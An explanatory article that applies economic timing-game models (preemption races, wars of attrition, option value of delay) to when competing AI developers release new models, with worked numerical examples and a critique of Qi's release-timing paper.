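# When competing AI developers release their models: game-theoretic models of launch timing

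## What a release decision involves and how a timing game describes it

A company that has nearly finished a new AI model must decide when to release it, meaning to make it available to customers or the public instead of using it only inside the company. The best date depends partly on what rival companies do, so the decision is a problem for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Since the 1980s, economists have used game-theoretic models called timing games, in which each player chooses when to act, to study when competing firms adopt a technology or launch a product. Several recent papers apply these models to AI developers to examine whether competition makes them release earlier, or with less testing, than they would if they decided together.

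On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper relatives of their flagship models within hours of each other, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *What AI slowdown?*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 first, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Willison (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna...*, put the gap at about an hour, while Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*, wrote of minutes. Anthropic cut its price by a fifth, to $4 per million tokens (word-sized pieces of text) of input and $20 per million of output. OpenAI halved the price of Sol to $2 and $10. Two other developers, xAI and Xiaomi, had released models the day before.

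Caijing's *同日推出"廉价模型"，OpenAI和Anthropic开打"价格战* (2026), a Chinese business report, gives as background Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public that autumn, OpenAI's slow growth early in the year, and pressure on both from Chinese open-weight models, which customers can download and run themselves. These circumstances explain a launch in September better than they explain a launch on the 22nd. OpenAI must already have had its two models ready, since it could not have built them in an hour. It may have chosen the same date independently, or it may have been holding finished models until Anthropic moved. The public record fits both explanations, but they describe different games, because the companies set their dates without watching each other in the first and OpenAI responded to Anthropic's launch in the second.

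The timing was also awkward because the companies released on the same afternoon after the heads of both had called, earlier that month, for pacing, a deliberate slowing of capability development so that safety work can keep up. Nolan points out that the new models were not a major step up in capability, so the launches did not strictly contradict those calls.

### What waiting buys and what it costs

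A developer that waits can usually release a better model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* announced an upgrade that comes close to the flagship GPT-6 Astra on coding and professional work, at the same price as GPT-6 Sol. If OpenAI had held GPT-6 Sol back until the upgrade was ready, the first Sol release would have been stronger, but OpenAI would have had no Sol model to sell in the meantime.

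Waiting also gives a developer more time to test its model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses and hardening the system before a limited preview in June 2026. A developer that skips this work may have to withdraw its model later. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic took its Fable 5 model off the market on 12 June, after outside researchers reported that they could bypass its safeguards and the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic put the model back on sale on 30 June with stronger security. A company can therefore reverse a launch, but it loses sales while the model is unavailable.

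However, a delay also loses revenue. Economists usually model this loss with a discount rate, r, the rate at which profit loses value the later it arrives. If r is 0.1 per year, a three-month delay lowers the value of a stream of profit by only about 2.5 percent, assuming that the whole stream starts three months later. But AI models go out of date quickly, and if a successor is due on a fixed day, each month of delay permanently removes a month of sales. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) includes a model of repeated releases in which each firm releases at least four times a year when a release costs 0.4 to 0.8 percent of annual revenue. At that pace, a firm replaces each AI model within about three months, so a one-month delay removes at least a third of the model's time on sale.

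A rival may release first and take customers or force a change of terms. In July, Anthropic let subscribers keep Fable 5 at no extra cost for longer than it had planned, probably because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was cheaper, according to The Decoder (2026). Governments can also change the release date. MacRumors (2026) reported that the Trump administration limited the launch of GPT-5.6 and that OpenAI agreed to begin with a small group of partners. Most of the formal models leave the government out at this stage and add it later as a rule-maker.

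### The parts of a timing game

To model a release decision as a game, an analyst has to specify the players, the dates they can choose, each player's payoff from every combination of dates, what each player can observe, and whether any player can commit to a date in advance.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, offers one of the simplest versions. Two firms start developing at the same moment, and each releases one model, once. A firm that releases at time t earns

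profit = e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × s

The term e^(−rt) is the discounting just described. Model quality, q(t), rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and v is what customers will pay for that quality. The last term, s, is the firm's share of the market. It equals m, the first-mover share, for the firm that releases first, 1 − m for the other firm, and one half for each if they release together. In Qi's baseline, m is 0.7 and r is 0.1. Discounting gives a firm a reason to release early, rising quality gives it a reason to wait, and the share term lowers the payoff of the firm that releases second.

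In Qi's model, a firm's market share depends only on the order of the launches, not on the gap between them. Suppose both firms plan to release on the same day. If one moves its launch forward by a moment, quality hardly changes, but its share jumps from 0.5 to 0.7 and its profit rises by 40 percent. Taken literally, this would mean that Anthropic secured 70 percent of the market on 22 September by launching an hour early, which is implausible. The assumption is reasonable when the follower launches months later, but not when it launches the same afternoon.

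The analysis below relies mainly on two payoffs. The leader payoff is what a firm earns if it releases first at a given date. The follower payoff is what it earns if its rival releases first at that date and it then responds as well as it can. If acting just before the rival gives a higher payoff than acting just after, firms rush to release, and economists call the game a preemption game. In a war of attrition, acting second gives the higher payoff, so each firm waits for the other. The same two firms can be in either game, depending on the payoffs.

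A firm can respond only to a launch, delay or test result that it knows about, so what the players can observe matters. Everyone sees a public launch, but hardly anyone outside a company sees what it is running internally. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this by assuming that a firm's internal capabilities become visible to others, and begin to produce profit and risk, only after a lag.

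Precommitment means fixing a release date in advance so that it cannot change in response to a rival. Announcing a date is not enough. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, scheduled the launch for 10am Pacific time on 9 July, but such a post does not stop the company from moving the launch if a competitor does something surprising. Precommitment requires something that prevents the developer from changing the date, or that would seriously harm the developer if it did.

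### Nash equilibrium and empty threats

An invented example shows how game theorists predict what players will do. Firms A and B can each release in spring or autumn. The whole market is worth 100 to a firm that releases in spring and 120 to one that releases in autumn, because the autumn model is better (the figures allow for discounting). The first-mover share m is 0.7, as in Qi. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

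| | B releases in spring | B releases in autumn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A releases in spring | 50, 50 | 70, 36 |
| A releases in autumn | 36, 70 | 60, 60 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. Here the only equilibrium is for both firms to release in spring, since a firm that switched to autumn would see its payoff fall from 50 to 36. If both planned to release in autumn, either could move to spring and earn 70 instead of 60. Both firms would do better if they both waited, but competition makes them release earlier than they would jointly choose, a small example of a race to the bottom.

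The result depends heavily on m. If m were 0.55, a firm that launched alone in spring would earn 55, less than the 60 it would earn if both waited. A firm that waited while its rival launched in spring would earn 54, more than the 50 it would earn by launching in spring too. Both firms would then wait without any agreement, because the reward for being first is smaller, not because they have become more cautious or public-spirited.

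Nash equilibrium has a weakness when players can see each other's moves. In the same market, suppose that B cannot finish a model before autumn. A chooses to release in spring or autumn, and B sees the choice. If A waits, both release in autumn and earn 60 each. If A releases in spring, B can either finish its model, which gives A 70 and B 36, or rush out an unfinished one in summer at a very low price, which gives A 45 and B 20. Before spring, B announces that it will rush if A releases in spring.

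If A believes this, it expects to earn 45 by releasing in spring and 60 by waiting, so it waits. This is a Nash equilibrium because A cannot gain by deviating given the threat, and B never has to carry the threat out. But the threat is a bluff, because once A had released, B would earn 36 by finishing its model properly and only 20 by carrying out the threat. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such bluffs by requiring that no player would gain by deviating at any point the game could reach, even points the players do not expect to reach. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, A ignores the announcement, releases in spring and earns 70.

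In the table, if both firms promise to release in autumn, each still gains 10 by breaking its promise. Qi likewise finds that unenforced promises do not change the release date, but that promises can delay release if others can observe and punish a breach.

### Release timing, safety effort and development speed

People use "AI race" for models of at least three different decisions, and it's easy to apply a result from one to another where it does not hold.

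One decision is when to release. Qi states that the firms in that paper choose only this, unlike in earlier work, where they choose how much to invest in safety or whether to develop safely at all. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) also studies timing, but in coarser time steps. Each of two firms can deploy in the first period, deploy in the second after a round of internal testing, or never deploy.

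Deciding how careful to be is separate from deciding when to release. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which firms race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) and divide their resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, so development goes faster and harm becomes more likely. Models of this kind don't include the decision whether to release a finished product.

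Firms also decide how fast to develop. Economists have studied this choice since the research-race models of around 1980, in which a firm sets the pace of its research by choosing how much to invest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* uses a model of this kind in which everyone's research also contributes to a shared hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet.

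Strictly, only models of when to release are launch-timing models, and the distinction matters for policy. Like the Chicago study, Qi finds that more competitors make things worse, but for a different reason: more firms share what the leader leaves, so releasing second is worth less and everyone releases sooner. A rule setting a minimum release date would directly address that problem, but it would do little about a firm that spends the extra months making its model more capable rather than safer. Firms in Qi's model cannot do this, because harm falls automatically as development time passes. Real developers can, so a finding about release dates applies to safety only to the extent that the extra time is spent on safety work.

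### The questions to settle, in order

To predict anything about a particular launch, an analyst has to know who gains from being first and by how much. Choi and colleagues list several advantages: early users supply data that improves the model, a developer can use its own best model to help build the next one, and customers who have built their work around one system find it hard to leave. They also cite research suggesting that the data advantage may be weak where rivals can obtain similar data or where learning soon levels off. The difficulty of switching also varies between customers. Willison, a software developer, adopted both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol as default models on the day they came out, but a bank that has rebuilt a department around one supplier could not switch that quickly.

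Release timing also depends on who learns from whom. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a launch reveals to everyone whether the technology is safe. Because developers build their systems in similar ways, the rival also learns something about its own system. A firm that expects to learn a lot this way has a reason to let the other go first, and if that reason outweighs the first-mover advantage, the rush to launch becomes a waiting game.

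The analyst then asks who bears the harm if the model turns out to be dangerous. Choi and colleagues separate the total harm to society from the part that the firm must pay for through liability. The smaller that part, the less a firm loses if an early launch causes harm. The calculation also changes if a disaster would hit every developer, because a firm that waits is still exposed to its rival's launch.

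The last question is what each firm can see, because the earlier answers affect a firm's behaviour only through what it knows or believes. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm can see that its rival has not launched, but it cannot see the rival's test results, so it does not know whether they were alarming.

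## Solving a preemption game: why the first launch comes too early

The two classic models of a race to adopt a new technology also differ in what a firm can see of its rival. Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, assumed that each firm picks its adoption date at the start and keeps to it. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let the firms watch each other and change their plans. This change makes the first adoption come earlier and leaves the first adopter no better off than the other firm.

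### Dates fixed in advance

In Reinganum's model, two identical firms already sell competing products. A cheaper way of making them becomes available, and the cost of adopting it falls over time, quickly at first and then more slowly. A firm that waits pays less to adopt, but it loses profit while only its rival has the new technology. Each firm commits to its adoption date in advance. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) explains that this precommitment is equivalent to assuming that neither firm learns of the other's move in time to react.

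In an invented example, two AI developers each sell an older model and have a successor that they could release at any time in the next twelve months. While both sell the old models, each earns 10 a month. If only one has released its successor, that firm earns 18 a month and the other earns 6. Once both have released, each earns 11. Releasing also has a one-off cost, say for computing capacity, which falls evenly within each month until it reaches 23.5 at the end of the seventh, then stays there. The example ignores discounting.

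| Months waited | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of releasing | 80 | 57 | 40 | 33 | 29 | 26 | 24 | 23.5 |

Releasing first raises a firm's monthly profit from 10 to 18, a gain of 8. The firm should wait as long as another month cuts the cost by more than 8, so it releases after two months. Releasing second raises monthly profit from 6 to 11, a gain of only 5, so the second firm should wait until three months have passed. Over the year the first firm earns 97 (two months at 10, one at 18 and nine at 11, less the cost of 40), and the second earns 92.

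Reinganum's general result is that two identical firms choose different adoption dates, and the earlier adopter earns more. *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology* (Reinganum, 1981) extended this result to many firms. If each adopter gains less than the one before, adoption spreads out over time even when the firms are identical and know exactly what the technology is worth.

With fixed release dates, the firm that earns 92 would earn only about 90 if it released a day before its rival. The rival would still release after two months, so the firm would sell alone for one day and then share the market, having paid slightly more than 40 to release.

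### How undercutting removes the leader's advantage

Fudenberg and Tirole let the firms react to each other. Suppose firm A plans to release after two months, but firm B releases a day earlier. A no longer has a reason to keep to its plan, because the best date for a second firm is three months. B therefore has the newer model to itself for a month and earns almost 97 instead of 92. But A can foresee this and release a day before B, B can release a day before that, and so on to earlier and earlier dates.

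The undercutting stops at one month, the preemption date, which is the earliest date at which leading earns as much as following. A firm that leads at one month pays 57 to release and sells alone for two months. It earns 88, and so does the follower, which still releases at three months. At any earlier date, leading earns less than following. For example, a firm that released immediately would earn 73 and its rival 84.

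Economists call the equal payoffs rent equalization, "rent" meaning the extra profit from a favourable position. In the example, both firms would have done better with fixed dates, which gave them 97 and 92. The leader uses up its advantage by releasing early at a high cost. The follower also loses, because it sells an old model against a new one for two months instead of one.

At the preemption date, both firms are indifferent between leading and following. One still moves because leading pays strictly more a moment later, so a firm that hesitates expects its rival to release first. But they need to avoid releasing at the same time. If both released after one month, each would earn 74, because both would pay the high cost and neither would have any time alone in the market. Fudenberg and Tirole had to devise a new kind of randomised strategy to handle this problem in continuous time. Steg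 (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, later checked the result by dividing time into separate periods and making them shorter and shorter. The symmetric equilibrium approaches the outcome that Fudenberg and Tirole described, with each firm equally likely to lead. The result therefore doesn't depend on firms being able to act at any instant, provided that they can act often.

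### When both firms wait

Fudenberg and Tirole found a second type of equilibrium, in which both firms adopt late and at the same time. In the example, the best common date is six months, when each firm would earn 102. A firm could earn at most 97 by leading, so neither wants to release early in the first three months. After three months, a firm that releases before the common date gets no time alone on the market, because its rival's best response is to release at once. Both would then earn less than 102.

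Six months is the best of many such dates. Any common date from about three and a third months to six months gives each firm at least 97, and each can be an equilibrium. The early race is also still an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, report that Fudenberg and Tirole regarded the equilibrium that is better for both firms as the natural one to expect.

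This is optimistic if the firms don't trust each other to wait. Steg found other equilibria in which the firms plan to adopt late together, but each believes there is a small chance at any moment that the other will move. The risk of being left behind then makes moving early as attractive as waiting. In the example, if such doubts begin after a month and a half, each firm's expected earnings fall from 102 to 92.5, even though both still plan to adopt late.

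Late release also requires fast replies. If a developer needed a month to respond to its rival's launch, the rival could release after five months, sell alone for a month and earn 108, so the plan to wait until six months would fail. If OpenAI was holding finished models until Anthropic moved on 22 September, it could reply within hours, and mutual waiting would be possible in principle. A developer with months of work left could not deter a rival from launching early in this way.

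The other requirement is that a launch hurts a rival that has not yet launched. In the example, the rival's profit drops from 10 to 6, so it replies quickly. If its profit stayed at 10, it would gain only 1 a month by releasing and would not reply until six months had passed. A firm that released after two months could then sell alone for four months and earn 118. AI developers with large existing businesses meet this condition better than new entrants, which have no sales to lose.

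### A worked case with Qi's payoffs

Qi applies Fudenberg and Tirole's reasoning to AI releases, using the payoff described earlier. The reason for waiting is now a better model, not a lower cost. In the numerical version, quality starts at zero and approaches a maximum of 1, customers pay in proportion to quality, and r is 0.1:

quality = 1 − e^(−t)

payoff = share × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t))

A firm with no rival has the whole market and only has to balance better quality against discounting. It should release when the proportional growth of quality has fallen to the discount rate:

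e^(−t) / (1 − e^(−t)) = 0.1

This gives e^(−t) = 1/11, so t = ln 11, or about 2.40. Quality is then 0.91 and the payoff is 0.715. Qi gives no unit for t, but if r is an annual rate, the firm develops its model for about 29 months.

With two firms and a first-mover share m of 0.7, we solve the game backwards, starting with the follower. Once its rival has released, the follower gets 0.3 of the market whatever it does, so it has no reason to hurry. It releases at 2.40, as a lone firm would, and earns 0.3 × 0.715 = 0.215. This payoff doesn't depend on when the leader released, as long as that was before 2.40.

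A leader at 2.40 would earn 0.7 × 0.715 = 0.501, far more than the follower, so each firm wants to go slightly before the other. Leading at time 1 still pays 0.400, and leading at 0.5 pays 0.262. At 0.3 it pays only 0.176, and a firm would rather follow. The two payoffs are equal when

0.7 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)) = 0.215

The first launch comes at t = 0.38, which is less than five months if the unit is a year. Quality is then 0.32, about a third of the quality a lone firm would release. Leader and follower each earn 0.215. If both had waited until t = 2.40 and split the market equally, each would have earned 0.358.

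The same calculation for other values of m gives these results:

| First-mover share m | First release | Quality at first release | Payoff of each firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.358 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.286 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.215 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.072 |

In the last column, each firm earns (1 − m) × 0.715 because the race pushes the leader's payoff down to the follower's. A larger reward for being first therefore leaves both firms with less. At m = 0.9, the two together earn a fifth of what they would earn by waiting and sharing the market.

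The first release date falls most sharply just above m = 0.5. Raising m from 0.5 to 0.55 moves it from 2.40 to 1.05. A firm loses little by releasing somewhat early, because quality grows slowly near the end and an earlier release is discounted less. At 1.05, discounted quality is still 82 percent of its maximum, so even a small gain in market share justifies releasing that early. In the spring-or-autumn example, both firms waited when m was 0.55, because getting ahead meant giving up half a year's improvement. Here a firm can release a moment before its rival, which gives up almost no improvement.

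Greater patience also does little to delay the first launch. Halving r to 0.05 moves a lone firm's release from 2.40 to 3.04, but with m at 0.7, it moves the preemption date only from 0.38 to 0.44. The result depends mainly on m, and later sections cover the launch records and experiments that bear on m's real size.

Late joint release, Fudenberg and Tirole's second equilibrium, cannot occur with these payoffs if m is above one half. Two firms that planned to release together at 2.40 would expect 0.358 each, and either could earn almost 0.501 by releasing a moment earlier. The rival cannot reverse this with a quick reply, because the order of release permanently fixes market shares in Qi's model. Qi's firms also have no earlier product on sale, so a rival's launch takes no current revenue from them. These assumptions remove the forces that made waiting possible in the earlier example. The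 dates in the table therefore apply best when a lead is permanent, and less to established developers that can answer a launch within days and win customers back.

### One leader and one follower

The consistent reading of Qi's model is that in equilibrium one firm releases at the preemption date, 0.38, and the other at 2.40, although Qi states that both release at 0.38. If both did, each would get half the market instead of 0.7 of it and would earn only 0.153. Either firm could earn 0.215 by letting the other go first and releasing at 2.40, so simultaneous release is not an equilibrium. Qi's own equation for the preemption date also assumes that the follower waits until 2.40.

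The correction makes the race look less harmful. Qi measures social welfare as the two models' value to customers minus the harm each causes, which is the square of one minus its quality. With both models released at time 0.38, welfare is −0.587, so society would be better off with neither. With the second model held until 2.40, welfare is about 0.06. That is still far below the best attainable value of 0.705, but most of the remaining harm comes from the first model rather than from both.

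On the consistent reading, two equal firms should release far apart, with a gap about five times as long as the leader's whole development time. Launches that come close together therefore need another explanation. They include the releases of November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all brought out frontier models within two weeks, which Qi presents as a striking confirmation of simultaneous release.

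### When one developer is faster

So far the two firms have been identical. Qi also considers a faster and a slower developer, and concludes that the faster one releases first and races harder than it would against an equal. The first conclusion is right, but the second doesn't follow from the logic of preemption. A leader is forced to release early by the threat that its rival will release first, and a slower rival poses less of a threat.

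Suppose the second firm's quality improves at half the speed, with m still at 0.7. Its early model is so poor that it would rather follow than lead until time 0.62. The faster firm knows this, so it can safely keep working until just before 0.62 instead of releasing at 0.38. It then earns about 0.303, well above the 0.215 it would earn as a follower, so the payoffs are no longer equal. Qi gets an earlier date because the condition in that part of the paper compares the faster firm's payoff from leading with the slower firm's payoff from following, and neither firm faces that choice. A developer that is clearly ahead can therefore delay its release somewhat, but it can delay less as its rivals catch up.

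### Three or more firms

In Qi's model, the first release comes earlier when there are more competitors, because the followers split equally whatever the leader leaves. If the leader's market share, m, is 0.7, each follower gets 0.3 of the market when there are two firms, 0.15 when there are three and 0.1 when there are four. The first release comes at 0.38 with two firms, 0.17 with three and 0.11 with four.

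Additional developers speed up the first launch in this model only because the model assumes that they take customers from the followers alone. The preemption date depends on the ratio of a follower's share to the leader's. If a third firm instead takes customers from everyone, and the leader still gets seven customers for every three that go to each follower, the leader's share falls to about 0.54 and each follower's to about 0.23. The ratio is unchanged, so the first release stays at 0.38.

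Qi's followers also don't race each other, because the second and third firms get the same share. If second place is worth more than third, another race begins as soon as the leader moves. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) models this race among any number of identical firms, each of which can make an investment whose cost falls over time. A firm that invests earns a flow of profit that shrinks as others join, and its earnings before investing don't depend on what its rivals have done. This last assumption rules out late joint adoption and keeps payoffs equal across firms, which Fudenberg and Tirole had shown is not guaranteed with more than two firms.

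The solution again works backwards from the last investment. The last firm has no rival left to beat, so it invests at the date that is best for it. The next-to-last investment happens when investing next-to-last pays as much as investing last. The timing of each earlier investment depends on the date a firm would choose for that place if it didn't have to race for it. If the next investment comes after that date, the firms race for the place and one of them takes it before the next investment. If the next investment comes before that date, no firm wants to pay the extra cost of going even earlier, so the two investments happen together.

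In the example graphed in Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, a firm earns 440 per period while it is the only investor and 300 while it is one of two. With only two firms, the first invests at time 10.1 and the second at 13.0. With a third firm, profit falls to 150 each once all three have invested. Second place is then worth much more than third, so firms race for it and the second investment moves forward to 11.0. A firm that could be first without a race would choose 11.4, so no firm wants to invest before 11.0. The first two firms therefore invest together at 11.0, and the third follows at 15.9.

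Adding the third firm therefore delays the first investment from 10.1 to 11.0, the opposite of Qi's result. Being first is worth less when another firm will soon follow, so there is less reason to hurry. If profit as one of two is 240 instead of 300, the third firm still delays the first investment, from 9.6 to 10.5, but there is no clustering. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2013), in *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game*, prove a related result for a market in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce: having more than two competitors does not make the first entry earlier. They also find that every entry except the first comes earlier than would be best for society.

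A third AI developer is likely to have both effects. It leaves less for each follower, as in Qi's model, and shortens the time for which a leader has the best model, as in Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's. The first effect should be stronger where customers are hard to win back, and the second where they switch easily. Because the two effects push the first launch in opposite directions, preemption does not always lead to earlier release when there are more developers. Later launches are different, because in the three-firm example the extra competitor brought the second investment forward by two periods.

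Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's model offers another possible explanation for the cluster of launches in November 2025. In the model, firms can move at the same time without coordinating or learning from each other, because they compete so intensely to be next. This happens only when a firm earns only a little more alone in the market than with one rival. In the three-firm example, profit with one rival has to be at least 280, or about 64 percent of the profit from being alone. If such a race produced the November cluster, the cluster is evidence that being first was worth little more than being second. That would be hard to reconcile with a market in which the first firm to release keeps 70 percent of the customers.

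## Finding out when waiting pays more than launching first

An analyst can tell whether firms are in a race or a war of attrition by plotting the leader and follower payoffs against the date of the first launch and checking which is higher at the earliest date a firm would want to launch.

### Comparing the two payoffs

In *Innovation timing games* (2005), Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube turned this comparison into a general method for games that earlier techniques could not solve. In Smirnov and Wait's short version, the first launch comes on the date when the lower of the two payoffs is highest, or on the earliest such date if there are several. The firms are in a race if the two payoffs are equal on that date, and in a war of attrition if the follower's payoff is higher.

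With Qi's payoffs and a first-mover share of 0.7, the lower of the leader's and follower's payoffs rises until 0.38, the preemption date found earlier, and then stays level until 2.40. If the leader keeps only 0.4 of the market, the game becomes a waiting game. The leader would earn less than the follower at every date, and the lower payoff peaks at 2.40, when the leader would earn 0.286 and the follower 0.429.

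The short version works only if following is at least as good as leading at the start and the follower never gains from the leader launching later. The second condition fails in the earlier example of two developers with older models on sale, because the follower loses less revenue the later its rival launches. In that example, the short version would pick the joint launch after six months and miss the race at one month. Smirnov and Wait's fuller method finds both, because it includes every date at which leading and following have equal payoffs and the payoff to leading is higher than at any earlier date. *General timing games with multiple players* (Matros, Smirnov and Wait, 2026) extends the analysis to larger numbers of unequal firms.

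Smirnov and Wait also show that firms can race to launch first without Qi's sudden jump in market share. In one of their examples, the firms race even though the leader's share rises gradually with the length of its lead. After the follower arrives, the leader's share is 1 − 0.5 × e^(−gap/2), where the gap is the time between the two launches. A very short lead leaves the market split almost evenly, while a lead of one unit of time gives the leader about 70 percent.

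### Why a follower may earn more

One reason waiting can pay more than launching first is that copying can be cheaper than inventing. In *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, Katz and Shapiro (1987) studied two firms competing to develop an innovation that the loser could then license or imitate. The loser may gain from its rival's success, and in that case the usual results about research races need not hold. Katz and Shapiro found that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult.

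*Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014) gives the innovator and the imitator different entry costs. The firms race to enter first when imitation is expensive and wait for each other when it is cheap. Their combined profit is highest at a cost in between, where they do neither. Most medicines are cheap for a generic manufacturer to copy without a patent in the way, but vaccines are expensive to imitate because a rival has to run its own clinical trials and master production steps that the finished product doesn't reveal. The cost of imitating an AI model probably lies between these two. A launch shows rivals which features customers will pay for and lets them study the model's answers, but they still have to train their own model and find the computing capacity to run it.

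A follower can also use the extra time to build a better product. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1995) models the period after a research breakthrough, when two firms can each sell what they have or keep improving it. Smirnov and Wait explain that this model can produce either a race or a "maturation" equilibrium, in which nobody rushes and the later firm earns more.

Smirnov and Wait use a similar market, in which all customers prefer higher quality but some will pay more for it than others. By their formulas, if switching supplier costs nothing, a firm alone in the market with a model of quality 1 earns 0.25 per period. When a follower arrives with a model of quality 2, it wins the customers who pay most and earns 0.33, while the first firm has to sell cheaply and earns 0.04.

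If the follower needed one extra period to reach quality 2, then, ignoring discounting, following would earn more only if both models stayed on sale together for at least seven-eighths of a period. If doubling quality took a year, that would be ten and a half months. Frontier developers replace their models much faster than that, so waiting for a better product is less attractive unless a short delay brings a large improvement.

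*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates what a better model is worth to a frontier developer. A firm level with its rivals has 27 percent of the market. Its share rises to 46 percent if it moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead in capability, and drops to 14 percent if it falls equally far behind. The paper concludes that the release race is a preemption game, but these figures don't establish that launching first pays more than launching second. They show a large reward for having a better model, and a firm can get ahead either by launching sooner or by working longer.

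Following also helps when the leader has to prepare the market. *Disruptive Timing*, a paper in Management Science, cites research showing that a firm that arrives too early may find neither customers nor suppliers ready. Samsung's 2019 folding phone had serious defects and lost the company a lot of money, although the experience helped it improve later versions. A follower can sell to customers who already understand the product, and may have cheaper components. An AI developer that waits may also learn from a rival's launch whether a new system is safe.

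How much these advantages matter depends on the type of innovation. Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube find a waiting game at any level of research cost when the innovation makes production cheaper, but only at high research costs when it makes the product better. A plausible reason is that when each extra month of development is expensive, the follower stops improving its product sooner, so the leader has less time alone in the market. Frontier AI development is expensive, so a waiting game is possible there too, at least where customers can switch easily.

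### Solving the waiting game

In the version of Qi's example where the leader keeps 0.4 of the market, neither firm launches before time 2.40. Until then the payoff from leading is still rising, so a firm loses nothing by waiting to see whether its rival goes first. After that, discounting outweighs the improvement in quality, so waiting reduces the payoff from leading.

If firm A were certain to launch at time 4, B would wait for it. A would then be the leader anyway, so it would do better to launch at 2.40. Two identical firms can behave the same way only if neither can predict when the other will launch. In this symmetric equilibrium, each firm launches at random, at a rate that leaves its rival indifferent between launching now and waiting a little longer.

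To find this rate, let V be the payoff from having the whole market, e^(−rt) × (1 − e^(−t)). Leading pays 0.4V and following pays 0.6V, so a firm gains 0.2V if its rival goes first. Meanwhile, the payoff from leading shrinks in proportion to the discount rate minus the growth rate of quality. Setting the expected gain from waiting equal to the loss gives

rate × 0.2V = 0.4V × (r − e^(−t) / (1 − e^(−t)))

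rate = 2 × (r − e^(−t) / (1 − e^(−t)))

With r at 0.1, the rate starts at zero and rises towards 0.2 per unit of time.

| Time | Leader payoff | Follower payoff | Rate at which each firm launches | Chance that neither has launched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.40 | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.282 | 0.422 | 0.10 | 94% |
| 4 | 0.263 | 0.395 | 0.16 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.241 | 0.361 | 0.19 | 50% |
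| 7 | 0.198 | 0.298 | 0.20 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.147 | 0.221 | 0.20 | 7% |

A firm with no rival would launch at time 2.40, but with two firms there is a 50% chance that neither has launched by time 5. Both firms would prefer an earlier launch, but each would prefer that the other launch first.

Each firm expects to earn 0.286, the same as if it led at 2.40. Together they expect 0.572, a fifth less than the 0.715 they would earn if one launched at 2.40 and the other immediately afterwards. Each firm also earned 0.286 in the race with a first-mover share of 0.6, but there the firms lost the advantage of leading by launching too early, while here they lose the advantage of following by launching too late. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, where racing firms end up with the follower's payoff and waiting firms with the leader's.

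A larger reward for following makes the wait longer. The median time to the first launch falls to 3.9 if the leader keeps 0.45 of the market and rises to 8.0 if it keeps only 0.3.

The firms can avoid this delay if both expect the same one to go first. That firm launches at 2.40 and earns 0.286, and the other follows at once and earns 0.429. Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube's method predicts this outcome because it leaves out random plans. The method doesn't explain why one of two identical firms would accept the smaller payoff. Smirnov and Wait assume that one has a slightly weaker bargaining position. Among AI developers, this might be the one that most urgently needs revenue.

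However the first launch happens, the second follows immediately, because a firm with no rival would already have released by then. Launches an hour apart, like those of 22 September, are therefore consistent with either a waiting game or coincidence.

The example probably exaggerates the advantage of launching an hour after a rival, because a follower needs time to copy features or learn from customers. If this took half a unit of time, each firm's launch rate would rise towards 0.23 instead of 0.2. The firms would still wait, but for somewhat less time.

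### Uncertainty and the option to wait

In the models so far, firms know exactly what a launch will earn. If they don't know, they have another reason to wait, because they may learn more about the market before spending money they can't recover. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice to launch open the option value of delay.

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) examines how a rival affects this value. In the model, two firms choose when to start research projects that compete for the same patent. The patent's value changes randomly over time, and once a firm has paid to start its project, success also comes at random. A firm with no rival should wait until the project's expected value exceeds its cost by some margin, which grows with the volatility of the patent's value. With a discount rate of 0.1 and no expected growth in the patent's value,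 Weeds's formula implies that the firm should wait until the project is worth 1.25 times its cost if volatility is 10 percent a year, and 1.93 times its cost if volatility is 30 percent.

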